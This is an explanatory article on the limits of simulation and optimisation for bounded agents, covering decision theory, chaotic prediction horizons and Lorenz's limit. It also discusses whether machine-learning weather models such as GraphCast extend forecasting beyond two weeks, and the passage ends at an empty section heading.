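# Limits of simulation and optimisation by bounded agents in chaotic or model-uncertain environments

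## What would it take to compute the best outcome?

Simulating a system means calculating how it will behave from a description of its present state and the rules by which it changes. Optimising means choosing the available action with the best consequences. Engineers, weather services, central banks and hospitals try to do both, but all have imprecise measurements, equations that leave things out, and computers too slow to try every option. They are bounded agents, a term for any person, organisation or machine with finite measurements, memory, computing power and time.

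These obstacles are part of a dispute about superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that there would be limits to what even such a system could predict, and that intelligence becomes much less useful where prediction fails. The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that this argument would apply equally to humans. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, accept the limits but doubt that anyone can infer from them which concrete feats are impossible.

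### Laplace's demon

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence without such limits in *Essay on probabilities*. It would know all the forces at work in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and it could carry out the calculation. Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for this intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon.

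Laplace had astronomy in mind when he described the demon. Alexis Clairaut had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and predicted that it would next pass the Sun at about the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted the prediction as confirmed. He thought the path of a single molecule of air is as regular as the orbit of a planet and looks different only because of human ignorance. He did not expect people to overcome this ignorance. He put the demon in a book about probability because he thought probability is what a mind uses when it knows some things and not others.

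Two centuries later, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, took the demon's power apart. They call the part of the world that someone wants to predict the target system. A model of it, in their sense, has a set of possible states and a rule that turns the state at one moment into the state at a later one (they add a way of measuring the size of regions of that set). If x₀ is the state now and φₜ is the rule for a time t ahead, the prediction is φₜ(x₀). A perfect prediction then takes three abilities:

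- unlimited computation, so that the demon can work out φₜ(x₀) for any starting state and any time, as fast as it likes;
- the true equations, so that φₜ is the rule the target system really follows;
- the exact present state, so that x₀ is where the system really is.

Frigg and colleagues add that if nature is partly random, the demon would have perfect probabilities instead of certainties. They also say that writers on prediction had discussed imprecise measurement and slow computation at length, but wrong equations much less.

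### From prediction to choice

Laplace's demon only predicts, and an agent that wants the best outcome needs more than prediction. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the standard list from decision theory: a set of actions to choose from, a set of possible states of the world (only one of which is true), and a function w(c, s) that gives the value of taking action c in state s.

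In this example, which uses invented figures, a dam operator must decide how much water to release on the evening before a storm. The reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres and now holds 80 million. A mild storm will add 20 million and a severe one 50 million. Each million cubic metres left in the reservoir afterwards is worth one point, for irrigation and electricity. Each million that overflows does five points of damage to the town below. The operator can release water that evening slowly enough to harm nobody, but that water is then lost.

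| Released tonight (million m³) | Value if the storm is mild | Value if it is severe | Average, if a severe storm has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −50 | 55 |
| 15 | 85 | 25 | 67 |
| 30 | 70 | 100 | 79 |
| 40 | 60 | 90 | 69 |

Releasing 40 million is worse than releasing 30 million whichever storm comes. Dominitz and Manski call such an action dominated, and report near-consensus that a sensible agent rules it out. Choosing among the other rows is harder, because keeping the water is best in a mild storm but disastrous in a severe one. The demon knows which storm is coming, so it always picks the best row and scores 100.

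Everyone else needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and the most widely discussed one is to maximise expected utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, it picks the c for which Σ p(s)·w(c, s) is largest. With a 30% chance of a severe storm, the operator maximises expected utility by releasing 30 million. The break-even chance is one in six, and below that, keeping the water has the higher expected utility. Decision theorists have other rules for agents without probabilities they trust, but disagree about which is best.

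Somebody has to judge how bad a flooded street is compared with a dry field before the calculation starts, and neither the demon's knowledge nor the formula provides that judgement. It can change the best decision even when the forecast stays the same. If an overflow did one point of damage per million instead of five, the operator facing the same 30% chance should keep all the water.

The formula also needs the whole spread of possibilities, not just a single best guess. In the example, the most likely storm is mild, and an operator who plans only for that storm releases nothing and averages 55. One who plans for the average inflow of 29 million releases 9 million and averages about 62. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, gives the example of a river whose forecast level is 10 metres with a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the flood wall is 12 metres high, someone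 who saw only the 10-metre forecast might think the river was safe, but the chance of a flood is about one in three. *Scenario-based model predictive control of water reservoir systems* (Cestari, Castelletti and Formentin, 2023) proposes calculating releases from a whole set of plausible inflows, generated from past data, because a release tuned to one predicted inflow can go wrong when the real inflow differs.

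So far we have assumed that the operator decides once. Real operators decide hour after hour and learn more as they go, so they need a policy, a rule that specifies an action for each possible sequence of observations. *Fill-and-Spill* (2024) describes about the simplest one for a reservoir, the "standard operating policy". The operator meets as much of the downstream demand as the stored water allows, keeps any surplus, and lets water spill when the reservoir is full. Operators rarely follow this policy strictly, because they prefer to save some water in case of a severe shortage.

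A good policy can beat every one-off decision. Suppose the radar will show by midnight which storm is coming, and the reservoir can release at most 15 million cubic metres after that. The operator can release 15 million now, and another 15 million at midnight if the storm turns out to be severe. This scores 85 in a mild storm and 100 in a severe one, an average of 89.5 against 79 for the best single decision, even though this evening's forecast is no better than before. Engineers often approximate such a policy by recalculating. In the method that *Balancing Operators Risk Averseness in Model Predictive Control* (2024) applies to floods, the operator plans a whole schedule of releases, carries out only the first step, and then plans a new schedule from the latest state of the reservoir.

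### Forecasts for actions nobody has tried

Filling in the table requires a forecast for every row, including releases that nobody has made. The demon can forecast these as easily as any others, because it can put any action into the true equations. A bounded agent learns largely from records, which contain only the outcomes of what people did. Dominitz and Manski's central argument is that nobody can observe how the same patient or town would have fared under the other treatment, and that collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

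Their arithmetic also applies to the dam. Suppose operators released water early before 20% of past storms, and the town stayed dry in 90% of those cases. Early release might have failed in all of the other 80% of storms or worked in all of them. If operators had released early every time, the town would therefore have stayed dry in somewhere between 18% and 98% of storms. Recording ten times as many storms in the same way would not narrow that range.

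Operators presumably released early when the forecast looked bad, so the remaining storms probably differ from the recorded ones and may not have gone the same way. Surveys have a similar problem when people do not respond. In an American election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, and the response rate was below 1.4%. Dominitz and Manski report that, without any assumption about the people who did not respond, his support could have been anything from 0.7% to 99.4%.

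An agent can narrow such an interval only with a different kind of information, such as an experiment that assigns actions at random or a theory it has good reason to believe. The dam operator has such a theory. Engineers understand how water moves through a reservoir, so the operator can calculate the effects of many actions that nobody has tried. Someone choosing a tax rate has far less reliable theory to work with.

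### What goes wrong when one ability is missing

Suppose first that the operator has the true equations and unlimited computing power, but only rough readings of the atmosphere. The operator cannot tell which storm is coming, but can run the equations from many starting states that fit the readings and count how many runs end in a severe storm. If the starting states reflect the real uncertainty in the readings, the resulting 30% is a probability the operator can rely on. The operator releases 30 million and averages 79, while the demon would average 100. Imprecise measurement causes the 21-point loss, which the operator can calculate in advance to decide whether better instruments are worth the money.

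Wrong equations are harder to notice. Suppose the operator's model assumes that the ground absorbs rain at a fixed rate, while in the real valley soil that is already wet sheds most of the rain that falls on it. No choice of rate makes the model right for both dry and wet weeks. Frigg and colleagues call this structural model error, as distinct from having the right equation with a wrong number in it. With exact readings, the operator would sometimes predict a small inflow with complete confidence when a large one is on its way. With the usual rough readings, the error distorts the probabilities. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance of the large inflow and the true chance is 30%. The operator calculates an average of 85 points for keeping the water and 73 for releasing 30 million, so they keep it, but in fact they average 55. More precise gauges would not fix this, and nothing in the calculation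 would reveal it. The operator could discover the error only by comparing past forecasts with what happened over many storms.

With too little computing power, an operator who has the right equations and exact readings may still not finish the calculation before the rain arrives. This is not a danger with one dam and four possible releases. But ten dams along a river, each with five gate settings that the operators can change every hour for a day, allow 5²⁴⁰ different schedules, a number with 168 digits. No computer can check them one at a time. Clever methods avoid checking most of them, but often can't guarantee finding the best one. *Towards Real Time Control of Water Engineering* (2025) sets out the full problem for a chain of hydropower stations, with later decisions written as a policy. An exact solution would require solving an infinite-dimensional equation backwards in time, and the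 paper's proposed method is an approximation.

### Which uncertainty can more knowledge remove?

For Laplace, all uncertainty was ignorance, which knowledge could in principle remove. Heninger and Johnson distinguish this kind of uncertainty from the kind that no effort can remove. The operator could reduce some doubt with more rain gauges, a proper soil survey and a faster computer. Some would remain, because every instrument has finite precision, heat keeps molecules jostling, and quantum physics rules out knowing a particle's exact position and momentum at the same time. Uncertainties this small usually make no practical difference, but they can matter under chaos, which is deterministic behaviour in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. Heninger and Johnson argue that in chaotic systems, uncertainty at the scale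 of atoms can make visible motion unpredictable surprisingly soon.

But an agent does not need to know everything the demon knows. A dam operator, for example, does not need to know where each raindrop lands. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) defends coarse-graining, which means describing a system by its large or slow quantities and leaving out the small or fast ones. The molecules in a room move chaotically, yet the pressure, volume and temperature of the air follow a simple law, pV = nRT. On this view, much apparent unpredictability comes from looking at the wrong variables.

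That is true of gases, but it may be too optimistic as a general rule. The gas law works because an enormous number of collisions average out. The operator's large quantity, the total rain on one valley in one night, may average out in the same way, or it may depend on where a single storm cell forms. We can find out only by measuring, and the answer may differ between tomorrow's rain and the rain two weeks from now.

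## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

Even a very simple system can be chaotic. Take an insect population x, measured as a share of the most its habitat can hold, and suppose that next year's population is always 4x(1 − x). This rule, called the logistic map, involves no chance. A population of 0.3 becomes 0.84 after one year and 0.5376 after two. Now suppose a forecast starts from 0.300001 because the count was too high by one insect in 300,000. After ten years the true population is 0.0434 and the forecast is 0.0430. After twenty years the true population is 0.942, close to the maximum, but the forecast is 0.033.

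### The horizon formula

While the gap between the forecast and the truth is small, it doubles each year on average. In general, the Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this growth. It is the average exponential rate at which nearby states of a system separate, and it is positive in a chaotic system. An initial error δ grows to roughly δ·exp(λt) after a time t. For the logistic map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year.

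A forecast stops being useful once its error reaches Δ, the largest error its user can tolerate. Setting δ·exp(λT) = Δ and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is as large as the system's normal fluctuations, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than one based on the system's long-run statistics.

T grows only with the logarithm of precision. Each tenfold reduction in δ adds (ln 10)/λ to T, which is 3.3 years for the insects. If the user can tolerate an error of 0.1, a count accurate to a millionth gives a useful forecast for about 17 years, a count accurate to a billionth for 27, and one accurate to a trillionth for 37. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. A better forecaster can reduce δ but not λ, which is a property of the system.

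### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates a limit on how far ahead a pinball game can be predicted, which he thinks holds for any intelligence. His board has three round disks at the corners of a triangle, each with radius R = 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

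Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that is off by a small distance db. Its angle of impact θ on the curved edge is then off by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Because the ball leaves at the same angle as it arrives, its new direction is off by 2dθ. After travelling the distance L to the next disk, it is off by 2L·dθ, which is at least 2L/R times the original error. With Heninger's numbers, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

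If an error in the ball's position grows fivefold with each bounce, after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, has become 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the middle may miss it completely. Ten times more precision adds only about 1.4 predictable bounces. A player who could place the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces, and atomic precision, which is ten thousand times finer, would add about six more.

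The figure of 12 bounces is generous because Heninger assumes that the player knows the ball's velocity and the board exactly, and uses a minimum factor of five, although glancing hits magnify errors more. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) uses a larger factor for colliding billiard balls, 1 + 2l/r, where r is a ball's radius and l is the distance between collisions. This factor includes the error already present before the hit. With Heninger's lengths, it would be six, and the ball would become unpredictable after just under 11 bounces.

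The starting error of one atom's width is harder to defend as an absolute limit. Heninger bases it on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the quantum trade-off between precision in position and precision in momentum, but for something as heavy as a pinball this trade-off matters only at far smaller distances. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the best compromise between the two leaves an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the next disk, and the formula then gives about 22 bounces. One atom's width makes more sense as an engineering limit, because the atoms in the ball and the disks never stop moving.

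So 12 bounces is too low as a limit for every possible intelligence, but Heninger's argument still holds. Precision ten million times finer than an atom's width extends the prediction by only ten bounces. Treating the ball with quantum mechanics from the start doesn't help either. Heninger explains that the region where the ball might be spreads at the same rate as the classical error, so the calculation ends with some chance of finding the ball almost anywhere. Skilled players mostly keep the ball away from the disks, which helps them control the game but does not make the bounces any easier to predict.

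### Three black holes

Some systems can magnify far smaller errors. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) simulated 1,212 trios of equal masses that start at rest and fall towards each other under Newton's law of gravity. Eventually one body escapes, leaving the other two orbiting each other. Because Newton's equations also work backwards in time, the researchers ran each simulation until the trio broke up, then ran it back for the same length of time to check whether the bodies returned to their starting positions. The bodies did not return when rounding errors had grown too large along the way.

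At roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half the trios failed this test. The researchers then gradually tightened the tolerance to 10⁻⁷⁰, and failures became rarer, but very slowly. The fraction that failed was about 1.4 × ε^0.029, where ε is the tolerance, so ten extra decimal digits of precision roughly halved it.

They applied this result to three black holes, each with a million times the mass of the Sun and about a parsec (3.3 light years) from the others. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths, the Planck length being the scale at which physicists expect their present theories of space and gravity to break down. With ε at 10⁻⁵¹, the formula gives a failure rate of just under 5%. In the trios that fail, changing the starting positions by less than one Planck length would change what happens.

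Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, repeated the test with bodies that were already moving at the start. They found that the share of unpredictable black-hole trios rose to about 30%, although they had expected less chaos because such bodies tend to stay further apart. The share rose partly because these trios last longer, which gives errors more time to grow. For trios of dust grains, the share was about 50%.

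These percentages come from Newtonian simulations of isolated, unstable trios, and nobody knows how real matter behaves at the Planck length. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart point out that the pull of other bodies usually disturbs a trio by more than a Planck length, so a real trio would become unpredictable even sooner. Errors grow much more slowly in most familiar orbits. Boekholt and colleagues cite an estimate that errors in the solar system take about five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), which leaves the planets predictable for a few million years.

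### Lorenz's stronger limit

In the examples so far, more precision always makes it possible to predict further ahead, even if only slightly. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere.

Lorenz is best known for a chaotic system of three equations, published in 1963, that crudely models a fluid heated from below. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that a forecast of this system can reach as far ahead as anyone likes if the starting error is small enough. The three equations do not describe how large and small motions in a fluid affect each other, so they cannot show how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Lorenz (1982) wrote that the weather's irregularity shows that it is unstable, but not how soon forecasts must fail.

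Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, modelled a fluid that moves on many scales at once. In the atmosphere, according to Palmer, errors in the position and strength of a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in smaller eddies faster still. Finer measurements leave errors at smaller scales, which grow faster, so they extend the forecast by less than they would if every error doubled in three days. At that constant rate, each tenfold gain in precision would add ten days to the forecast, and forecasters with good enough instruments could predict next season's storms.

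Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can predict low-pressure systems seven days ahead. If engineers halve the width of the boxes, and errors at the smaller scale double twice as fast, they gain three and a half days. The next halving gains one and three-quarter days, and each later halving gains half as much as the one before. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) days, which never exceeds 14 however small the boxes become.

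Whether such a sum has a limit depends on how much energy the small eddies contain. Lorenz assumed that an error spreads from one eddy to eddies twice as wide in roughly the time the first eddy takes to turn over. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives this time as proportional to k^((n−3)/2), where k is the wavenumber, which doubles when the width of the eddies halves, and the energy falls off as k⁻ⁿ. Lorenz took n = 5/3 for the atmosphere. Each halving then adds 63% as much time as the one before, and the sum is about 2.7 times its first term. If n were 3, every halving would add the same amount of time and the sum would have no limit, as in ordinary chaos.

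A more general calculation also gives a finite limit on prediction time. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes that smaller errors grow at a faster rate, following a power law. If the rate is aδ⁻ˢ instead of a constant λ, an error takes (Δˢ − δˢ)/(as) to grow from δ to Δ. As measurement improves and δ approaches zero, this time approaches the finite limit Δˢ/(as), whereas T in the ordinary horizon formula grows without limit.

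Lorenz's model, with values resembling those of the Earth's atmosphere, gave a horizon of about one hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Other early estimates were seven and ten days. The next section covers measurements of how close real forecasts have come to these limits.

The Lyapunov exponent is a poor guide to systems like this, because it describes the growth of the smallest errors. Those errors grow fast at first, but their growth slows while they are still small compared with a storm. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* tested a toy model of the atmosphere with fast small motions and slow large ones. For a user who could tolerate large errors, the forecast lasted much longer than the simple formula predicted.

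### Is the limit proven?

Nobody has proved that the atmosphere has a finite horizon of this kind. Mathematicians have proved that in two dimensions the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, allow forecasts as far ahead as anyone likes if the initial error is small enough. This seems to contradict Lorenz's model, which was two-dimensional.

Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) reconciled the two results in *Atmospheric predictability*. The proof relies on viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out the smallest eddies. When n is less than 3, the guarantee breaks down as a model includes ever smaller eddies, unless it is fine enough to include those that viscosity smooths out. Leung and colleagues say that this remains practically impossible. Below that scale, more precision would presumably let forecasts reach further ahead again, but only slightly, because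 errors in such tiny eddies double so quickly.

Palmer says nobody knows whether the limit on predicting three-dimensional fluids is a strict property of the equations. He relates the question to an open problem about whether the equations' solutions always stay smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that some do not. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nobody had independently verified the proof at that point. Even a correct proof would concern one special vortex and leave open how far ahead anyone can predict ordinary weather.

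Some meteorologists doubt that the tiniest disturbances matter. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules wipes out such a small disturbance. Palmer (2024), in a reply with the same title, calls this argument plausible but heuristic, and cites recent work suggesting that even the motion of single molecules could matter.

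The evidence is better for a narrower claim. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) concludes from simulations and past weather forecasts that the effect probably exists, though only intermittently, for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the eddies that viscosity smooths out. In many real forecasts, errors in the large-scale pattern may be the main problem instead. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble forecasts (many runs from slightly different starting states) of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such errors, which forecasters can still reduce, may often limit regional forecasts.

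### What stays predictable

The insect population is below 0.25 in a third of all years, between 0.25 and 0.75 in another third, and above 0.75 in the rest. These proportions follow exactly from the rule 4x(1 − x) and hold for almost every starting population. The share of years below x is (2/π) arcsin √x. A forecaster who can't predict whether year 60 will bring a plague can therefore still estimate how many plague years to expect in a century.

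Boekholt and colleagues similarly found that a rough simulation and a very precise one could give the same trio quite different lifetimes, but the overall distributions of lifetimes were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.72). They caution that there is still no sound theory of why approximate simulations get the statistics right. An isolated trio's total energy and angular momentum also stay fixed even when its motion is chaotic. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart report that in the most chaotic trios these totals determine the eventual fate, while the exact starting arrangement hardly matters.

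In the atmosphere, averages and slow changes remain predictable for longer than daily weather. Leung and colleagues say that useful forecasts beyond about two weeks come mainly from averaging over time and from the slowly varying parts of the climate system. A forecaster might know that next month will probably be wet without knowing which days it will rain.

The horizon also changes with the state of the atmosphere. Weather services estimate it with ensemble forecasts, typically of about 50 runs. If the runs stay close together, the weather is in a predictable state. But an ensemble does not predict beyond the horizon. Leung and colleagues point out that once the errors reach their full size, the forecast probabilities match the long-run frequencies.

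Those frequencies can still be useful. If three in ten storms at that time of year are severe, the dam operator from the first section can choose a single release a month ahead just as well as on the evening before, when the forecast gave the same odds. A superintelligence would choose the same release, unless it found a slow part of the climate that shifted the odds. It could not match Laplace's demon, which would know which storm was coming.

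In some chaotic systems, even the probabilities of different outcomes are unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe multistable chaos, in which the long-run statistics depend on the starting state, and non-stationary chaos, in which the statistics themselves change unpredictably. They add that some patterns can persist even then, such as how a fluid's energy is spread over eddies of different sizes, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

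## Have machine-learning models moved the limit of weather forecasting?

Meteorologists usually put the limit of day-to-day weather forecasting at about two weeks. In the past few years, models that learn from past weather have overtaken the best physics-based models on most measures. In one experiment, such a model followed the real weather for almost a month, but the researchers had used that month's weather to choose the model's starting point, so nobody could have issued the forecast in advance.

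### Where the two weeks come from

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit to a simple calculation, though people often credit it to Lorenz and his fast-growing small errors. In 1966, Charney and colleagues reported that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, so a forecast whose starting errors are a seventh as large as the weather's normal fluctuations would be useless by then.

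Later estimates are a little longer. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 calculation by Zhang and colleagues that starting errors ten times smaller than today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other researchers treated one run of a detailed model as the truth and tried to predict it with a second run of the same model, so that none of the error came from the equations. Errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging an ensemble cancels some of the random error, and Buizza and Leutbecher found some skill in such averages up to about 23 days ahead. The limit therefore depends on the region and on what counts as skill.

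### How forecasters measure skill

Forecasters score departures from normal, because a forecast that January will be cold deserves no credit. At each point on the map, they subtract the long-run average for that date from both the forecast and the outcome. The anomaly correlation, r, is the correlation between the two resulting maps, and it is 1 if the patterns match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The quantity mapped is usually the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up, where large waves in the wind steer the storms below. Vonich and Hakim use the common rule that a forecast has practical skill while r is at least 0.6. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) applies a stricter test to its own main model, and *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) tracks how many days pass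 before r falls below 0.8.

A forecast reaches the 0.6 threshold shortly before the prediction horizon. Let σ be the typical size of a real departure from normal, and r the correlation between forecast and real departures. If the forecast departures are as large as the real ones, the mean squared error is 2(1 − r)σ². Always forecasting the long-run average gives an error of σ², so the forecast loses its advantage when r falls to 0.5.

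A forecaster can lower this error to (1 − r²)σ² without knowing anything more about the weather, by multiplying every forecast departure by r. When r is 0.6, the error falls from 0.8σ² to 0.64σ², but the map then shows weaker storms than the forecaster expects. Machine-learning models that minimise squared error over several days learn to blur their forecasts in much the same way, which makes them look better than they are when compared with physics-based models. Shrinking every departure equally leaves r unchanged, so it helps to check r as well as the error. For ensembles, forecasters use a third score, which compares the whole range of predicted values with what happened.

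### Today's forecasts

A physics-based model calculates the atmosphere's next state from equations for motion, heat and moisture. A machine-learning model is a neural network that learns from about 40 years of past weather to predict the next state from the current one, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, forecasters feed each output back in as the next input. The best-known examples are GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and Pangu-Weather, from Huawei. Both learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model.

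ECMWF put its own machine-learning model, the AIFS, into regular service in February 2025 and added an ensemble of 51 forecasts that July. Haiden and colleagues estimate that, for large-scale patterns outside the tropics, machine-learning models can forecast about eight hours further ahead than ECMWF's physics-based model with the same accuracy. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower for most variables up to 15 days ahead, and its rain forecasts gain up to a day of lead time.

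Those gains are large for this field; Haiden (2026) reports that the physics-based model's forecasts of temperature near the ground have improved by about 1% a year. But all the gains are at lead times within the old limit. ECMWF still describes forecasts for the third and fourth weeks as very challenging, even when they predict only average conditions.

### A month-long forecast made with hindsight

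Vonich and Hakim asked how much better GraphCast's forecasts would be if the model started from a different state. They ran a forecast from the ERA5 state for a given moment and measured its error against the weather that followed. Then they calculated how the error would change with each starting value, such as the temperature or wind at one grid point. They adjusted all the values slightly to reduce the error and ran the forecast again. Each round replaces the starting state x with x − η ∂L/∂x, where L is the forecast error and η sets the size of the adjustment.

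They first did this for a two-day forecast, with up to 100 rounds of adjustment, and then lengthened the forecast three days at a time. Fitting a long forecast all at once works badly because many small changes look promising but don't lead to a good fit.

Vonich and Hakim repeated the procedure for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, a year that was not in GraphCast's training data. Fitting the starting states to the next 14 days reduced the mean squared error at day ten by 86% on average, with a range of 77% to 91%. The average reduction corresponds to a drop of about 63% in the typical size of an error. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the fit to 32 days. The anomaly correlation then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at day 33.

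The adjustments were small. About 1.5 kilometres above sea level, they typically changed the temperature by a third of a degree, which is about as large as the errors in such reconstructions. (Whether an agent could make changes like these in the real atmosphere is a question about control, which a later section takes up.)

A forecaster could not have made these adjustments at the time, because the procedure uses the weather of the following weeks as its target. Vonich and Hakim also did not find a general correction that would work without hindsight. On average, their adjustments strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. Almost all of the benefit came from details specific to each date, and the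 temperature and wind adjustments for one date had little in common with those for a few days later.

The starting state also has to be very precise. In GraphCast, small differences between two starting states double about once a day. At that rate, an error would grow about a billionfold in thirty days. For fits longer than 14 days, Vonich and Hakim needed a number format with more digits, because the usual one could not represent small enough adjustments. Weather stations and satellites do not come close to measuring the atmosphere that precisely.

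### Did the adjustments correct the weather or the model?

Vonich and Hakim nevertheless thought their result counted against the two-week limit. If errors from small eddies ruin every forecast within two weeks, no starting state on GraphCast's coarse grid should give a useful forecast for a month. They suggested that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly.

But a good starting state can exist even where nobody could use it to predict anything. For the insect population in the previous section, someone with 20 years of counts could find a starting value that reproduces them all, since the true value does. A forecaster whose initial count was off by one insect in 300,000 would still fail by year 20. GraphCast's case is more surprising because its equations are not the atmosphere's true ones. The adjustments may have corrected real errors in the ERA5 starting state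 or offset GraphCast's own errors.

A second model can help separate these explanations, because a more accurate starting state should improve any good model's forecasts. Vonich and Hakim gave all 732 adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. Its average error reduction peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day, and some of its forecasts became worse. Part of the difference arose because GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart, while Pangu-Weather could use only one of them, and because the researchers had to convert that state to a finer grid. Even so, they concluded that much of the adjustment was specific to GraphCast, although their earlier study of a single heatwave had suggested the opposite.

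Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then tried correcting the model instead of the starting state. For 36 dates in 2017, they made small changes to GraphCast's parameters, which reduced the error over ten days by 76%. Adjusting the starting state reduced it by 79%, and doing both reduced it by 80%. Because the two corrections work about equally well, we can't tell from a large improvement whether the original error was in the model or the starting state.

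They next used Pangu-Weather to check changes to the starting state. In each round, the computer proposed a change to the starting state and a change to GraphCast. It kept the change to the starting state only if both models' forecasts improved. If only GraphCast's forecast improved, it kept the change to GraphCast instead. In the first stage of the fitting, only 17% of the proposals led to a change in the starting state.

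| How the starting state was adjusted | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| To improve GraphCast alone | 79% | 14% |
| Keeping only changes that improved both models | 31% | 21% |

These figures are for errors in the 500-hectopascal height over ten days. The gap between the two models narrowed from 64 percentage points (before rounding) to 10. When Vonich and Hakim combined the second kind of starting state with the matching changes to GraphCast, the reduction in GraphCast's error rose to 75%. So most of GraphCast's original improvement probably came from offsetting its own errors. The part of the improvement that both models share is more likely to be a real correction to the weather record, but it still depends on hindsight, and both models may have picked up the same mistakes from their shared training data.

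In a further test, Vonich and Hakim fitted a separate correction to GraphCast for each day of the forecast, which reduced the error by 87%. They warn that a method this flexible may just be fitting the particular weather sequence it was given. They now say this possibility casts doubt on their earlier reading of the 30-day result as evidence that the atmosphere is more predictable than people thought.

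ECMWF has met the same dependence between model and starting state in its daily work. The AIFS starts from an estimate of the current weather made with the physics-based system. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded that system, with improvements that include closer links between ocean and atmosphere (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*). Tests before the change showed that the new starting states made the existing AIFS less accurate, increasing its errors in temperature near the ground by up to 20%. ECMWF had to retrain the model on the new kind of data.

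### The missing butterfly effect

Another problem with using GraphCast to test Lorenz's limit is that his argument depends on very small errors growing much faster than large ones, which machine-learning weather models do not seem to reproduce. Selz and Craig found this in 2023 by giving Pangu-Weather slightly different starting states. The smallest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in a physics-based model, but in Pangu-Weather, which is still chaotic, small and large differences grew at the same moderate rate. GraphCast behaves similarly, so a long forecast made with it cannot show that fast-growing small errors are harmless in the real atmosphere.

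Newer models produce ensembles by adding random variation as they run. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The study ran 50 forecasts with each model from a single date in June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America, and measured how far the winds in the forecasts drifted apart. In all four models the differences spread from smaller to larger scales, as theory predicts, but the models still struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales.

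The evidence for that second finding is weaker than it sounds. At wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, the differences in three of the models started out about as large as they could get, so there was no growth to observe. Only NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, started with much smaller differences, and these did not grow as they should have. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's coarse grid or its training may be the cause.

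### Why a less detailed model can forecast better

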